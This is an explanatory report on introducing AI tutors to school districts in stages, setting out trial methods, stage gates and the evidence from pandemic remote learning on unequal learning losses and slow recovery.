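# Staged rollouts of AI tutors: pilots, trials, monitoring and stopping rules in the light of pandemic remote learning

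## What is an AI tutor, and what is a staged rollout?

School districts are deciding whether to give every pupil an AI tutor at once or to introduce one in stages. An AI tutor is software that holds a dialogue with a pupil to help them learn. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to write replies in ordinary language. Chatbots already give pupils feedback on their work in some American districts (Gaines, 2026, *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*). Miami-Dade in Florida has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school pupils, according to *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), a post by Accelerate, an American organisation that funds evaluations of classroom software. Los Angeles, however, has barred all its pupils from AI tools for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews its policy (Merod, 2026,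 *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

Neither district has much research to go on. In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University counted 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect, only five of which tested a tool for pupils in American schools.

The argument for giving every school the tutor at once is that, if it works, pupils who have to wait miss out with every month of delay. A licence for the whole district is also easier to explain to parents than a lottery between schools. The argument for a staged rollout is that the district doesn't know whether this tutor improves what its pupils can do by themselves, and once everyone has the tutor, there are no pupils without it to compare them with.

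### Forms of AI tutor

Pupils practised maths with tutoring software long before language models existed. In the older programs, an author writes the questions, the likely wrong answers and a hint for each, and the software picks from these. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, notes that such systems struggle when a pupil asks something outside the prepared paths. An AI tutor composes a new reply each time, so it can deal with almost any question. This also means nobody can check its replies before pupils see them, as a publisher can with a bank of hints.

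The term "AI tutor" covers more than chatbots that students use directly. Chris Agnew, who directs Stanford's AI Hub for Education, said in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, that people who hear the term picture "a young person engaging directly with a chatbot".

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, answers whatever the pupil types. If the pupil enters the equation 3x + 5 = 20, the chatbot will usually solve it and show the steps, which the pupil can then copy.

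A hint-only tutor leads the learner through a problem without giving the answer. A well-known example is Khanmigo, which the American education charity Khan Academy designed to work this way. With the same equation, it might ask what the pupil could subtract from both sides.

A few paragraphs of hidden instructions can turn a general chatbot into a tutor that gives only hints. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 for an experiment in a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The hidden prompt for GPT Base contained the current problem and an instruction to act as a tutor. The prompt for GPT Tutor also contained the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without the answer. According to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the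 message that GPT Base pupils sent most often was "What is the answer?"

An AI can also draft messages for a human tutor, who decides what the pupil sees. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Eedi is a maths platform on which pupils answer multiple-choice questions. When a pupil in the tutoring group got one wrong, a chat opened, and in some of these chats Google's model LearnLM drafted the tutor's messages. LearnLM was given the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception that usually leads to that answer. A human tutor read each draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the platform sent the message.

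In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested a looser arrangement in which human tutors could press a button during a chat to see three suggested replies, then use, change or ignore them. Pupils never dealt with the software directly, so Tutor CoPilot is a borderline case of an AI tutor.

The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* ranks tutoring products by how much human contact they keep, and reports thinner evidence for products that keep less of it. A district that buys a general chatbot because of good results from supervised drafting is relying on evidence about a different product.

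### Remote learning as a precedent

In March 2020, schools in most countries closed their buildings within a few weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19. Teachers moved their lessons to video calls, learning platforms and printed packs. Some school systems reopened by that summer or autumn. Others, including many large American districts, kept pupils at home for much of the 2020–21 school year or alternated days at home with days in class. On average, pupils learned less than earlier year groups had, and the losses were unequal and slow to reverse.

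Pandemic remote learning is a precedent because teaching changed for almost everyone at once and nobody had planned a comparison group. Afterwards, researchers could compare pupils in 2021 with those in earlier years, or districts that reopened early with districts that reopened late. Neither comparison isolates the effect of remote teaching. Earlier year groups had not lived through a pandemic, and a district's reopening date depended on local politics, infection rates and parents' wishes, any of which may be related to test scores in other ways.

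Pandemic remote learning is only partly comparable to AI tutoring, because an emergency forced it on schools and it replaced the classroom, whereas a district chooses an AI tutor and usually adds it to lessons with a teacher. We therefore can't predict from the record of 2020 and 2021 that AI tutors will lower scores, but it does show, with good measurements, what happens when a whole system changes its teaching first and looks for the effects later.

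### How a trial measures an effect

Suppose a district has ten schools, each with 100 seventh-grade pupils (aged about 12), and wants to know whether an AI tutor improves their maths. It could test the pupils in September, give them the tutor and test them again in June. Scores would rise, as they do every year. *EEF view*, an article in the British teachers' magazine Tes, explains that pupils are progressing all the time, so a before-and-after comparison can't show whether they would have done as well or better without the tool. Giving the tutor to schools that volunteer and comparing them with the rest is little better, because the volunteers probably have more enthusiastic head teachers and more working laptops.

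Randomisation means drawing lots for who gets the tool. According to Torgerson and Torgerson (2025), in *Randomised Trials in Education*, if every school has the same chance, the draw eliminates selection bias, the distortion that arises when schools that take up a tool differ from those that don't. The two groups will still differ somewhat, but only by luck, and statisticians can work out how large those differences are likely to be.

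The district draws five of its ten schools by lot, which is called cluster randomisation because it selects whole schools rather than single pupils. A trial can also draw pupils individually, as the LearnLM Team did on Eedi. In an ordinary classroom that is awkward, because pupils with the tutor sit beside pupils without it and the teacher may change the lesson for all of them. Bastani and colleagues therefore assigned about fifty whole classes. Pupils in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so 1,000 pupils in ten schools provide much less information than 1,000 pupils drawn individually. The Youth Endowment Fund, in its *YEF Analysis Guidance* (2026), tells the evaluators of its trials to allow for this in their calculations.

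In June all 1,000 pupils sit the same maths test on paper. Pupils in the five tutor schools average 52 marks out of 100, and pupils in the other five average 50.

Of the 500 pupils in the tutor schools, 200 used the tutor regularly and averaged 58, while the 300 who ignored it averaged 48. The pupils who chose to use it were probably stronger or more diligent to begin with, so treating the ten-mark gap as the tutor's effect would bring back the selection bias that the lottery had removed. Comparing all 500 pupils who were offered the tutor with all 500 who were not avoids this bias, and gives a difference of two marks. This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone offered the tool, whether or not they used it.

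The term "intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis" comes from medicine. According to the HTA Glossary, this analysis is preferred because it keeps the randomised groups equivalent and reflects how unevenly people use treatments in real life. Uneven use is normal in schools. In one study of 181,000 pupils with access to a maths platform, cited by the National Student Support Accelerator, 41% never logged on. Delivery problems can also prevent use. When laptops did not arrive on time for a few sessions in the Turkish school, Bastani and colleagues still counted those classes in their assigned groups.

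A district may also want to know how the tutor affected the pupils who used it. If the offer did nothing for the 300 who ignored it, and no pupil in the other five schools had the tutor, then the whole gain came from the 200 users, or 40% of the group. Two marks divided by 0.4 is five marks each, so half of the ten-mark gap came from the tutor and half was there already. Wang and colleagues reported both sorts of figure for Tutor CoPilot. The gain in pupils passing a short end-of-lesson quiz was 4 percentage points when their tutor had access to it and 14 points when the tutor used it. Both figures are correct, but a district budgeting for a tool that many people won't use should plan on the smaller one.

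A difference of two marks on one test can't be compared directly with a difference of three marks on another that is harder or has more questions, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of pupils' scores around the average. If the SD on the June test is 20 marks, roughly two-thirds of pupils score between 30 and 70, and a gain of two marks is 0.1 SD. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the year group to ahead of about 54% of it. In the exam that Bastani and colleagues set, the SD in the group without AI was 0.28 of full marks, so 0.1 SD was just under three marks out of 100.

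The effect size also depends on which spread you divide by. Statisticians often adjust for pupils' earlier scores, which makes a trial more precise but shrinks the remaining spread. If earlier scores account for half of the variance (the square of the SD), the remaining spread is about 14 marks, and the same two marks would become 0.14 SD. For cluster trials, the Youth Endowment Fund asks evaluators to use the full, unadjusted spread.

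This arithmetic doesn't show that the tutor caused the two-mark difference. If the averages of these ten schools ordinarily differ by about five marks, a lottery could produce the same difference without any tutor, by happening to pick slightly stronger schools. A district would need more schools, or good data on earlier scores, to distinguish the tutor's effect from chance.

The June test was on paper so that pupils would take it unaided, meaning without the AI tutor or any other AI. An unaided test measures what pupils can do alone, while a score earned with the tutor open measures the pupil and the software together, and a general chatbot can supply most of it. Bastani and colleagues included both kinds of measurement in each 90-minute session. A teacher went over a topic, pupils worked through practice problems with or without an AI tutor, and then everyone shut their laptops and sat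 a closed-book exam whose questions closely matched the practice problems. The GPT Base pupils beat the group without AI in practice but did worse than that group in the exam, which a dashboard of practice scores would not have shown.

### Staged rollouts and stage gates

A staged rollout introduces a tool to successively larger groups, moving to the next stage only if the results meet a written condition set beforehand, called a stage gate. The ten-school district might begin with two classes in which a human tutor checks every message, go on to the five schools drawn by lot, and then offer the AI tutor to all ten.

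In a staged rollout, results from the first batch of schools can hold back the second. Many districts already phase in new software because laptops and training arrive in batches, but this is not a staged rollout if the second batch starts in January regardless of what happened in the first. The district has to write down the threshold for going ahead before it pays for licences and trains its teachers, because after that it has an incentive to judge the results good enough.

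The trial on Eedi produced a figure that a district could use at the first gate. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and when the supervising tutors went back over their corrections, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. That is about one error in 720 messages, which would pass if the district set its limit at one in 500. But the tutors reviewed only the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count leaves out any error that a tutor approved without noticing. A district that plans to drop the human check at the next stage should also have someone read a sample of the approved messages, because without that check errors will reach pupils. The gate between five schools and ten would depend on the unaided test and on the weakest pupils' scores taken separately, since an average can rise while they fall behind.

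AI products can also change within a single school year. Khan wrote in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that a frank remark he had made about Khanmigo referred to its first version, which his organisation has since revised. By the time the LearnLM Team published its trial, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, and the team advised anyone repeating the work to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accelerate repeats a related warning from EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, that evidence for an established product rarely applies to its recently added AI features. So approval at each gate should specify the version that passed, and a district should repeat the early checks when the supplier changes the underlying model.

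## Who lost learning under remote instruction, and how is that known?

In the United States, pupils at high-poverty schools lost the most learning during the pandemic. They spent more weeks in remote lessons than other pupils, and remote lessons also set them back further. In *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic*, Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues (2022) found this using test scores from 49 states and Washington, DC. Their maths sample covers 2.1 million pupils at almost 10,000 schools. The journal version is *The Educational Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction during the Pandemic* (2023).

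### How the researchers measured a loss

The scores come from MAP Growth, a test made by the non-profit NWEA and used in about 3,000 American districts. The test adjusts the difficulty of its questions to a pupil's earlier answers, so it works even for pupils far below their grade level. Nearly all pupils took it at school in the three relevant autumns, 2017, 2019 and 2021. The researchers identified the type of teaching in 2020–21 from weekly records kept by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which separate remote, hybrid (partly at home, partly in class) and in-person teaching. They counted a school as high-poverty if more than 75% of its pupils qualified for free or cheaper lunches, and as low-poverty if fewer than 25% did.

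Simply comparing 2021 scores with 2019 scores would have misled them, because some groups were already progressing more slowly before the pandemic. So they began with pupils who had taken the test in both 2017 and 2019, and estimated how the 2019 score depended on the 2017 score, the pupil's race and gender, the school's poverty level and the test dates. Then they put the 2019 scores of a later set of pupils, who had reached grades 3 to 8 by 2021, into the same formula. This gave the score each pupil would have reached in autumn 2021 if the old pattern had continued. The loss is the shortfall:

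loss = expected score in 2021 − actual score in 2021

Among pupils of the same race with the same maths score in 2019, those at high-poverty schools were 0.34 SD behind those at low-poverty schools by 2021. Before the pandemic, such pupils typically fell about 0.18 SD behind over two years, so the method counts only the remaining 0.16 SD as a pandemic loss. NWEA's own national reports did not make this adjustment, so the losses they gave for each group included the widening that was already typical before the pandemic.

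A loss in this sense is slower growth than expected. A pupil with a loss may still have learned a good deal.

### Losses at high-poverty and low-poverty schools

Pupils at schools that did no remote teaching in 2020–21 still fell about 0.17 SD short in maths, with little difference between rich and poor schools. Goldhaber and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the spring of 2020, when every school closed for a time, and to the strain of the pandemic.

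Losses were larger where schools taught remotely for most of the year, and among those schools they were larger at high-poverty ones. The working paper's introduction gives losses of 0.46 SD at high-poverty schools and 0.30 SD at low-poverty schools. Its main chart, adjusted for pupils' race and earlier scores, gives 0.44 and 0.26. The American Economic Association's *Unequal growth in learning* (2023), a summary of the journal version, repeats the adjusted figures. In an article on the Los Angeles news site LAist, Kane put the losses at 22 weeks of in-person maths teaching at mostly remote high-poverty schools and about 13 weeks at mostly remote low-poverty ones.

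Equivalently, a fully remote year was associated with an extra loss of 0.20 SD at low-poverty schools and 0.36 SD at high-poverty schools, compared with a year in person. The size of the 0.16 SD difference is uncertain, with a range of about 0.09 to 0.23 SD, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Among schools that taught in person all year, the maths gap between high-poverty and low-poverty schools did not widen (0.002 SD), but the reading gap widened by 0.038 SD. Goldhaber and colleagues suggest that children learn maths mostly at school, while reading depends more on parents, so stress at home could hold back reading even when schools were open.

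### Incidence and impact

High-poverty schools spent about 5.5 more weeks in remote teaching than other schools. In the states that relied on remote teaching most, such as California and Illinois, the difference between high-poverty and low-poverty schools was nine weeks. In Florida, Texas and other states that reopened early, the difference was two weeks, with high-poverty schools remote for three weeks and low-poverty schools for one.

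The extra weeks of remote teaching are a difference in incidence, meaning who is exposed to a change and how much. The larger loss from a given amount of remote teaching is a difference in impact. Goldhaber and colleagues asked which did more to widen the maths gap, and their published figures are detailed enough to repeat the calculation. The losses in this table are relative to a full year of in-person teaching.

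| | Low-poverty schools | High-poverty schools |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2020–21 in remote teaching | 14.7% | 33.5% |
| Share of 2020–21 in hybrid teaching | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| Extra maths loss from a fully remote year | 0.201 SD | 0.359 SD |
| Extra maths loss from a fully hybrid year | 0.033 SD | 0.150 SD |

The contribution of incidence to the gap is the difference in exposure multiplied by the loss at high-poverty schools. These schools spent 18.8 percentage points more of the year in remote teaching, which widened the gap by 0.188 × 0.359, or 0.0675 SD. They spent 11 points less in hybrid teaching, which narrowed it by 0.110 × 0.150, or 0.0165 SD. The net effect of incidence was to widen the gap by 0.051 SD.

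The impact component is the extra learning that pupils at high-poverty schools would have lost with the same exposure as low-poverty schools. It is 0.147 × 0.158 = 0.023 SD for remote instruction plus 0.530 × 0.117 = 0.062 SD for hybrid instruction, or 0.085 SD in total.

The next table lists these two figures alongside the other sources of the wider gap. The reading column comes from the online appendix by Goldhaber and colleagues.

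| Source of the wider gap between high-poverty and low-poverty schools | Maths (SD) | Reading (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' race and earlier scores | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Widening at schools that stayed in person | 0.002 | 0.038 |
| Incidence of remote and hybrid teaching | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| Impact of remote and hybrid teaching | 0.085 | 0.052 |
| Total | 0.168 | 0.146 |

Impact accounts for about half of the wider maths gap and incidence for a little under a third. If the low-poverty schools' losses are applied to the difference in exposure instead, incidence comes to 0.034 SD and impact to 0.102 SD, so impact accounts for more of the gap under either method.

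Nearly three-quarters of the impact figure comes from hybrid teaching, even though a hybrid year did much less harm than a remote one. Hybrid teaching has a large weight in the calculation because low-poverty schools spent over half the year in it. A mild change can widen a gap more than a severe one if it reaches many more pupils.

If these estimates reflect cause and effect, giving high-poverty schools the same mix of teaching as low-poverty schools would have removed only 0.051 SD of the widening in maths, leaving about 70% of it. Offering every pupil the same AI tutor would not produce equal results either, as a later section explains.

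### Losses between schools and within them

Goldhaber and colleagues also found that, among pupils with similar earlier scores, Black pupils lost 0.101 SD more in maths than white pupils, and Hispanic pupils lost 0.077 SD more. When they compared pupils only with others at the same school, these gaps shrank to 0.036 and 0.032 SD. In the same comparison, the extra loss among pupils who had started in the bottom quarter of scores, compared with those in the top quarter, shrank from 0.078 to 0.022 SD.

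Roughly two-thirds of the extra loss among Black pupils came from the schools they attended, where pupils of every race tended to lose more. The variance of school effects on maths scores rose by 81% between 2017–19 and 2019–21. A school's poverty level and its share of remote and hybrid teaching together account for about two-thirds of that rise.

An official in 2021 who compared Black and white pupils only within the same school would have underestimated both the inequality in learning loss and the total loss. The racial gap in losses was less than 0.04 SD within schools, but a further 0.065 SD lay between schools. The comparison would also have missed the loss that Black and white pupils shared, and white pupils lost about 0.2 SD.

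A district could make the same mistake with an AI tutor. If teachers across a school rely on the software and explain less, everyone's scores may fall together while the gaps between classmates hardly change. To detect this, the district has to compare schools with and without the tutor, and look at high-poverty and low-poverty schools separately.

Fahle, Kane and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern between American school districts in *School District and Community Factors Associated With Learning Loss*, which used scores from about 7,800 districts in 41 states. Losses varied widely, but racial and economic groups in the same district lost similar amounts. According to eSchool News' *COVID learning loss likely to linger without intensive work* (2023), the team concluded that where children lived mattered more than their family's income, background or internet speed.

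The two studies don't fully agree. Goldhaber and colleagues did find that high-poverty schools lost more from remote teaching than low-poverty schools in the same district. This may be partly because the teams used different tests and the scores that Fahle and colleagues used run into 2022. In both studies, though, an official who looked only at differences between classmates would have missed most of the learning loss.

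### Evidence from other countries

The American comparisons depend on districts that made different choices, whereas the Dutch government closed every school for eight weeks from 16 March 2020. Dutch primary pupils sit national tests in January or February and again in June, so in 2020 the tests fell on either side of the closure. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Engzell, Frey and Verhagen, 2021) compared pupils' progress between the two tests with progress over the same months from 2017 to 2019. The researchers had scores for about 350,000 pupils aged 8 to 11 and had registered their hypotheses and method in advance.

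Dutch pupils lost 3.16 percentile points on average, or 0.08 SD. They gain 0.3 to 0.4 percentile points a week in a normal year, so the loss equals about 8 to 10.5 weeks of learning. On those figures, pupils learned almost nothing during the eight weeks at home. Engzell and colleagues call the Netherlands a "best-case" scenario because it has the highest rate of broadband access in the world and funds its schools fairly equally.

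The researchers also checked whether weeks away from a classroom had merely made pupils perform badly on the day. They used a short timed test of reading words aloud, which doesn't depend on what a class has covered that term. Scores on it fell only about a third as much as scores on the main tests, so most of the drop in the main scores probably reflects things that pupils hadn't learned.

Children of the least-educated parents, about 8% of pupils, lost around 40% more than the average pupil. When Engzell and colleagues allowed for differences between families, the worst-affected group's excess loss was about 60%. Every school closed for the same eight weeks, so the gap reflects a difference in the impact of closure, not its length.

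The Dutch result doesn't settle whether disadvantaged children's extra loss arose within schools or between them. The researchers adjusted for each school's usual rate of progress over four years, but not for any unusual drop the school had in 2020, so some of the extra loss may come from the schools these children attend. In a commentary on the study, *Inequality in learning is a major concern after school closures*, van de Werfhorst (2021) points out that the losses varied with a school's mix of pupils as well as with family background. A district with good records would do best to track losses by both.

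Eight weeks was short compared with the worldwide average of almost 95 school days closed between March 2020 and February 2021, according to *Sharp increase in inequality in education in times of the COVID-19-pandemic*. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning*, Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found an average loss of 0.14 standard deviations (SD). This is roughly 35% of a school year's learning, since pupils normally improve by about 0.4 SD a year. The typical loss was about twice as large in maths as in reading, and most estimates that compared richer and poorer pupils pointed to a wider gap between them.

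That average is based mostly on data from rich countries. About half of the 291 estimates in the review are American. The review covers only four middle-income countries (Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and South Africa) and no low-income ones. The typical loss was 0.37 SD in the middle-income countries and 0.12 SD in high-income countries. Betthäuser and colleagues also left out 19 studies that they judged to have a critical risk of bias. Several of the studies they assessed found that poorer pupils were under-represented in the later tests, and not all of those studies adjusted for it.

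Reviews that cover more countries report somewhat larger losses. Di Pietro's *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement* (2023), which used a more balanced set of countries, found a loss of about 0.19 SD. *A meta-analysis of students' academic learning losses* (2025) found a loss of 0.20 SD across 103 studies from 45 countries. *Learning Loss and Recovery from the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an Asian Development Bank review by Dela Cruz, Adona and colleagues, covers more developing countries than rich ones and includes only studies with credible comparison groups. It estimates that pupils lost about 1.1 years' worth of learning from a year of closure, before any recovery once schools reopened.

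Brazil kept its schools closed for longer than almost any other country. In *The impacts of remote learning in secondary education during the pandemic*, Lichand, Doria and colleagues (2022) studied grades 6 to 12 in São Paulo's state schools, which went remote at the very end of the first school quarter of 2020, when little but the exams remained. Pupils took all of that year's standardised tests from home, but they had been taught in class before the first one. The researchers compared the change in scores between the first and last quarters of 2020 with the same change in 2019. Pupils gained 0.44 SD in 2019 and 0.32 SD less than that in 2020, so they learned little more than a quarter of what they would have learned in class.

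A simpler comparison, of scores before and during remote learning, misleadingly suggests that pupils learned more remotely. Scores were 0.65 SD higher in the last quarter of 2020 than in the last quarter of 2019, but the 2020 tests covered a simplified curriculum, pupils had two days to finish them instead of a couple of hours, and some pupils had stopped taking them. A district that moves its tests onto home laptops in the same year that it introduces an AI tutor could misread its scores in the same way.

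Lichand and colleagues also measured the share of pupils with neither a maths nor a Portuguese grade on record for the quarter, which they treated as a warning sign that those pupils might drop out. The share rose from 1.7% to about 8%. Average test scores don't reflect this harm, because pupils who have stopped taking part usually have no score.

### Were the losses due to remote teaching?

American districts were not randomly assigned to remote instruction. Goldhaber and colleagues concede that stress among families might have both lowered scores and led officials to keep buildings closed. If so, some of the learning loss at remote schools would have happened even if they had stayed open.

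The researchers checked whether schools that went remote in 2020–21 had already been progressing differently in 2017–19, when remote teaching could not have been the cause. The differences were small, and the researchers subtracted them. They also compared schools within the same district, where officials had made one decision for all of them, and the extra loss at high-poverty schools remained, at 0.18 SD for a remote year. That is fairly strong evidence that remote teaching did more harm at high-poverty schools. The within-district comparison can't measure the average harm, because schools in one district had the same recorded mode of teaching and the average effect cancels out.

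Better evidence on the average comes from São Paulo. From November 2020 some municipalities let high schools resume classes in person, while middle schools stayed remote until the end of the year. After at most five weeks of classes, high-school scores there had risen by about 0.023 SD relative to municipalities that had not reopened, while middle-school scores had not moved. Stress in the community would presumably have held back pupils of both ages, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Lichand and colleagues knew which municipalities allowed reopening but not which schools reopened, so the effect on pupils who went back was probably larger.

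Sean Reardon of Stanford, who worked with Fahle, told the university's Graduate School of Education that school closure was "only one among many factors" behind the changes in scores. The 0.17 SD loss at schools with no remote teaching in 2020–21 supports his view. Remote teaching explains the widening of the American maths gap much better than it explains the whole loss.

Infection rates also varied, and poorer areas often had more cases. When Goldhaber and colleagues adjusted for county infection rates, population density and how urban each school was, the gap in remote instruction between high-poverty and low-poverty schools fell only from 5.5 to 4.6 weeks. In São Paulo, test-score losses did not rise with local cases or deaths. In the United States, however, Chalkbeat's *COVID learning loss driven more by school and community factors* reports larger maths losses in counties with higher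 death rates. Losses from remote teaching were also smaller where people trusted local institutions, and larger where more adults were anxious or depressed. Kane told Chalkbeat that such conditions explain only a "little bit" of why remote districts fared so differently.

The most awkward problem is that some kinds of school are missing more pupils' scores than others. Goldhaber and colleagues could use only pupils who had both an earlier and a later score, and 29% of those who took the test in 2019 had no score in 2021, compared with 25% for the 2017 group. That overall rise was small, but in the online appendix a fully remote year is associated with a drop in the follow-up rate of about 23 percentage points at low-poverty schools and 15 at high-poverty schools, compared with a year in person. In *How much did children really learn with remote classes during the pandemic?*, an article on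 the São Paulo research, the researchers note that pupils who drop out are usually not doing well, so studies that leave them out may underestimate the harm. The effect on the American gap is less clear. Follow-up fell more at remote low-poverty schools than at remote high-poverty schools, so if the missing pupils had struggled, the measured gap between the two kinds of school could be too wide.

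The researchers dropped schools that had tested fewer than 60% of a grade and adjusted for the share of pupils tested at the remaining schools, which barely changed the results. They also rebuilt the prediction formula using only pupils with scores in all three years. This raised the estimated loss from a remote year from 0.36 to 0.40 SD at high-poverty schools and left it at 0.20 SD at low-poverty schools. No adjustment can recover the scores of pupils who never came back to take the test. A district running a staged rollout can reduce the problem by tracing absent pupils during the trial and checking whether more are missing from the schools with the tutor.

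## How far were the losses recovered, and at what cost?

American pupils have regained part of their losses in maths but kept losing ground in reading until 2024. By spring 2025, only Louisiana had returned to its 2019 level in both subjects, according to *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (Turner, 2026). By then, schools had received about $190 billion in federal pandemic relief.

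These results come from the Education Scorecard, a yearly report by researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth, including Kane and Reardon. The team puts state test results for roughly 35 million pupils in grades 3 to 8 on one national scale to compare districts in different states. It reports scores in grade levels, each equal to a quarter of the gap between average scores in grades 4 and 8 in 2019, or roughly what a pupil learns in a year.

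### Rich, poor and middle-income districts

Between 2022 and 2025 the richest and poorest districts improved most. Districts in the middle, where 30% to 70% of pupils receive subsidised lunches, improved least, according to Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds "U-Shaped Recovery"* (2026).

Federal aid probably explains much of this pattern. In *U.S. Learning Rebound Underway According to Education Scorecard* (Hough, 2026), Kane says that Springfield, a poor district in Massachusetts, received about $10,000 per pupil, while Framingham, a better-off district in the same state, received about $2,500. The richest districts got little aid but had money of their own. Based on their estimate of how each dollar of aid affected test scores, the researchers calculated that scores in the average high-poverty district would have stayed at their 2022 level without the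 money.

The poorest districts have recovered only a fraction of their losses. *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds* (Donald, 2026) reports that pupils in the poorest schools fell by an average of 0.7 grade levels in maths between 2019 and 2022, and that high-poverty districts remain the furthest below their own 2019 scores. The previous year's Education Recovery Scorecard report, *Pivoting from Pandemic Recovery to Long-Term Reform*, found that by spring 2024, 14.1% of districts in the richest tenth had recovered in both subjects, against 3.9% in the poorest tenth. The maths gap between affluent and low-income districts was 11% wider than before the pandemic.

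Average scores can also rise without the pupils who lost ground having caught up. The Scorecard covers grades 3 to 8, so children who were in grades 5 to 8 in 2020–21 had moved on to high school by spring 2025, and most of that spring's third-graders had not yet started school in 2020–21. Part of the recovery may therefore come from less affected children replacing more affected ones. A district has to follow the same pupils over time to find out whether they have recovered.

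Absence has held back the recovery a little. In 2024–25, 23% of pupils were chronically absent, missing at least a tenth of school days, compared with 15% before the pandemic. The 2025 edition of the *Education Scorecard*, from Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research, found that a ten-point rise in this share goes with about 3.2 more days of absence per pupil, so an eight-point rise means about two and a half extra days each. If absence had returned to its old level, the recovery would have been 0.03 to 0.05 grade levels larger. That is small compared with the half a grade level that the average pupil had lost in maths by spring 2022 (*Education Scorecard*, 2026).

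### The decline that began around 2013

American scores began to fall about seven years before the pandemic. Between 1990 and 2013 the average maths score rose by more than two grade levels. It then stalled and fell, and reading fell further. On average, reading scores fell as much per year between 2017 and 2019 as between 2019 and 2022. Reardon told Turner that anyone looking only at the past 10 or 12 years of scores "wouldn't really know there was a pandemic effect".

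Remote teaching cannot explain all of the decline in reading scores, because part of it came before the pandemic. In 2024 the average reading score was 0.47 grade levels below 2019 and about two-thirds of a grade level below its earlier peak, so roughly 0.2 grade levels of that decline came before any school closed. If scores would have kept falling at their earlier pace without the pandemic, then the pandemic added little or nothing to the national decline.

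This objection applies much less to the comparisons between remote and in-person schools. Goldhaber and colleagues measured losses against pupils' progress between 2017 and 2019, so their benchmark already includes the decline. A national decline also can't explain why remote schools lost more than in-person schools over the same two years, unless it happened to speed up more where schools went remote. The 0.17 SD shortfall at schools that taught in person throughout 2020–21 does look doubtful, because an accelerating decline would appear there too.

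Maths scores also changed as they would after a sudden shock. They dropped sharply between 2019 and 2022, then immediately started rising at about the same yearly rate as before 2013. A slow cause such as social media would be unlikely to produce both the drop and the rebound.

It is harder to establish whether the harm from remote teaching has lasted. High-poverty schools spent the longest in remote lessons and high-poverty districts are still the furthest behind, but poverty might slow recovery whatever caused the loss. The evidence supports the conclusion that remote teaching caused a large extra loss in maths, mainly at high-poverty schools, and that the districts with most of those schools had not made up their losses four years later, despite receiving most of the aid. Scores in 2019 are also a poor target for recovery because they had been falling since 2013.

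Nobody has shown what started the decline. The Scorecard team suspects it began because states stopped holding schools to account for test results and, at about the same time, teenagers began spending much more time on social media. Neither explanation fits the evidence perfectly. Chalkbeat's *Tom Kane has tracked years of U.S. test scores* points out that scores also fell in the early grades, where few children use social media. Accountability seems to have helped maths most, but reading has declined most persistently.

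### Results from PISA 2025

Scores have fallen in many other rich countries. OECD (2026) reported that average reading and maths scores in the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, were the lowest on record. The round tested 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies. Across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, reading fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025 and maths by 22. Pupils of this age gain about 20 points in a year, so the falls equal almost a year and a half of learning in reading and just over a year in maths. Half of the fall in reading came after 2022.

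The pupils who took the 2025 test were 10 or 11 years old when the pandemic began. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* compares reading trends with the length of school closures between February and June 2020 and finds no simple relationship. Sweden kept its schools open, and its reading scores later fell by about 21 points. Colombia and Costa Rica closed schools for around 20 weeks; Colombia's scores fell by about 9 points and Costa Rica's did not change significantly. This is weak evidence on the effect of closures, because the countries differ in many other ways and some of the longest closures came after June 2020. It does count against using weeks of closure as a measure of lasting harm. The OECD suggests that good remote teaching, family resources and later catch-up work may have softened the effect.

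PISA 2025 also recorded a narrower gap between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils, because advantaged pupils' scores fell further. Between 2022 and 2025 they lost 20 points in reading, while disadvantaged pupils lost 4. A district that judged an AI tutor only by the gap between two groups would count a result like that as a success.

American PISA scores in maths and science were roughly flat between 2022 and 2025, while reading fell. The OECD attached a warning to the American results because too few schools had responded fully, and it could not tell whether the scores were too high or too low. More than 40% of the American pupils who sat the test did not fill in the questionnaire, so there is no breakdown by family poverty or race. Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that the Education Department acknowledged a month-long pause in PISA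 work that spring, which left some questionnaires undelivered.

### Aid that came before the measurements

Congress approved the relief money in three packages of $13.2 billion, $54 billion and $122 billion, the last in the American Rescue Plan of spring 2021. States cancelled their tests in spring 2020 and did not have to test every pupil in 2021. The Scorecard team discarded the 2021 results because the pupils who sat the tests were not typical. Regular testing did not return to every state until spring 2022, a year after Congress approved the last package.

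Congress had no test results, so it divided the money using Title I, an existing formula for sending federal funds to poor districts. Poverty turned out to be a fairly good predictor of which districts had lost most. But districts like Framingham often had large losses and were not poor enough to receive much.

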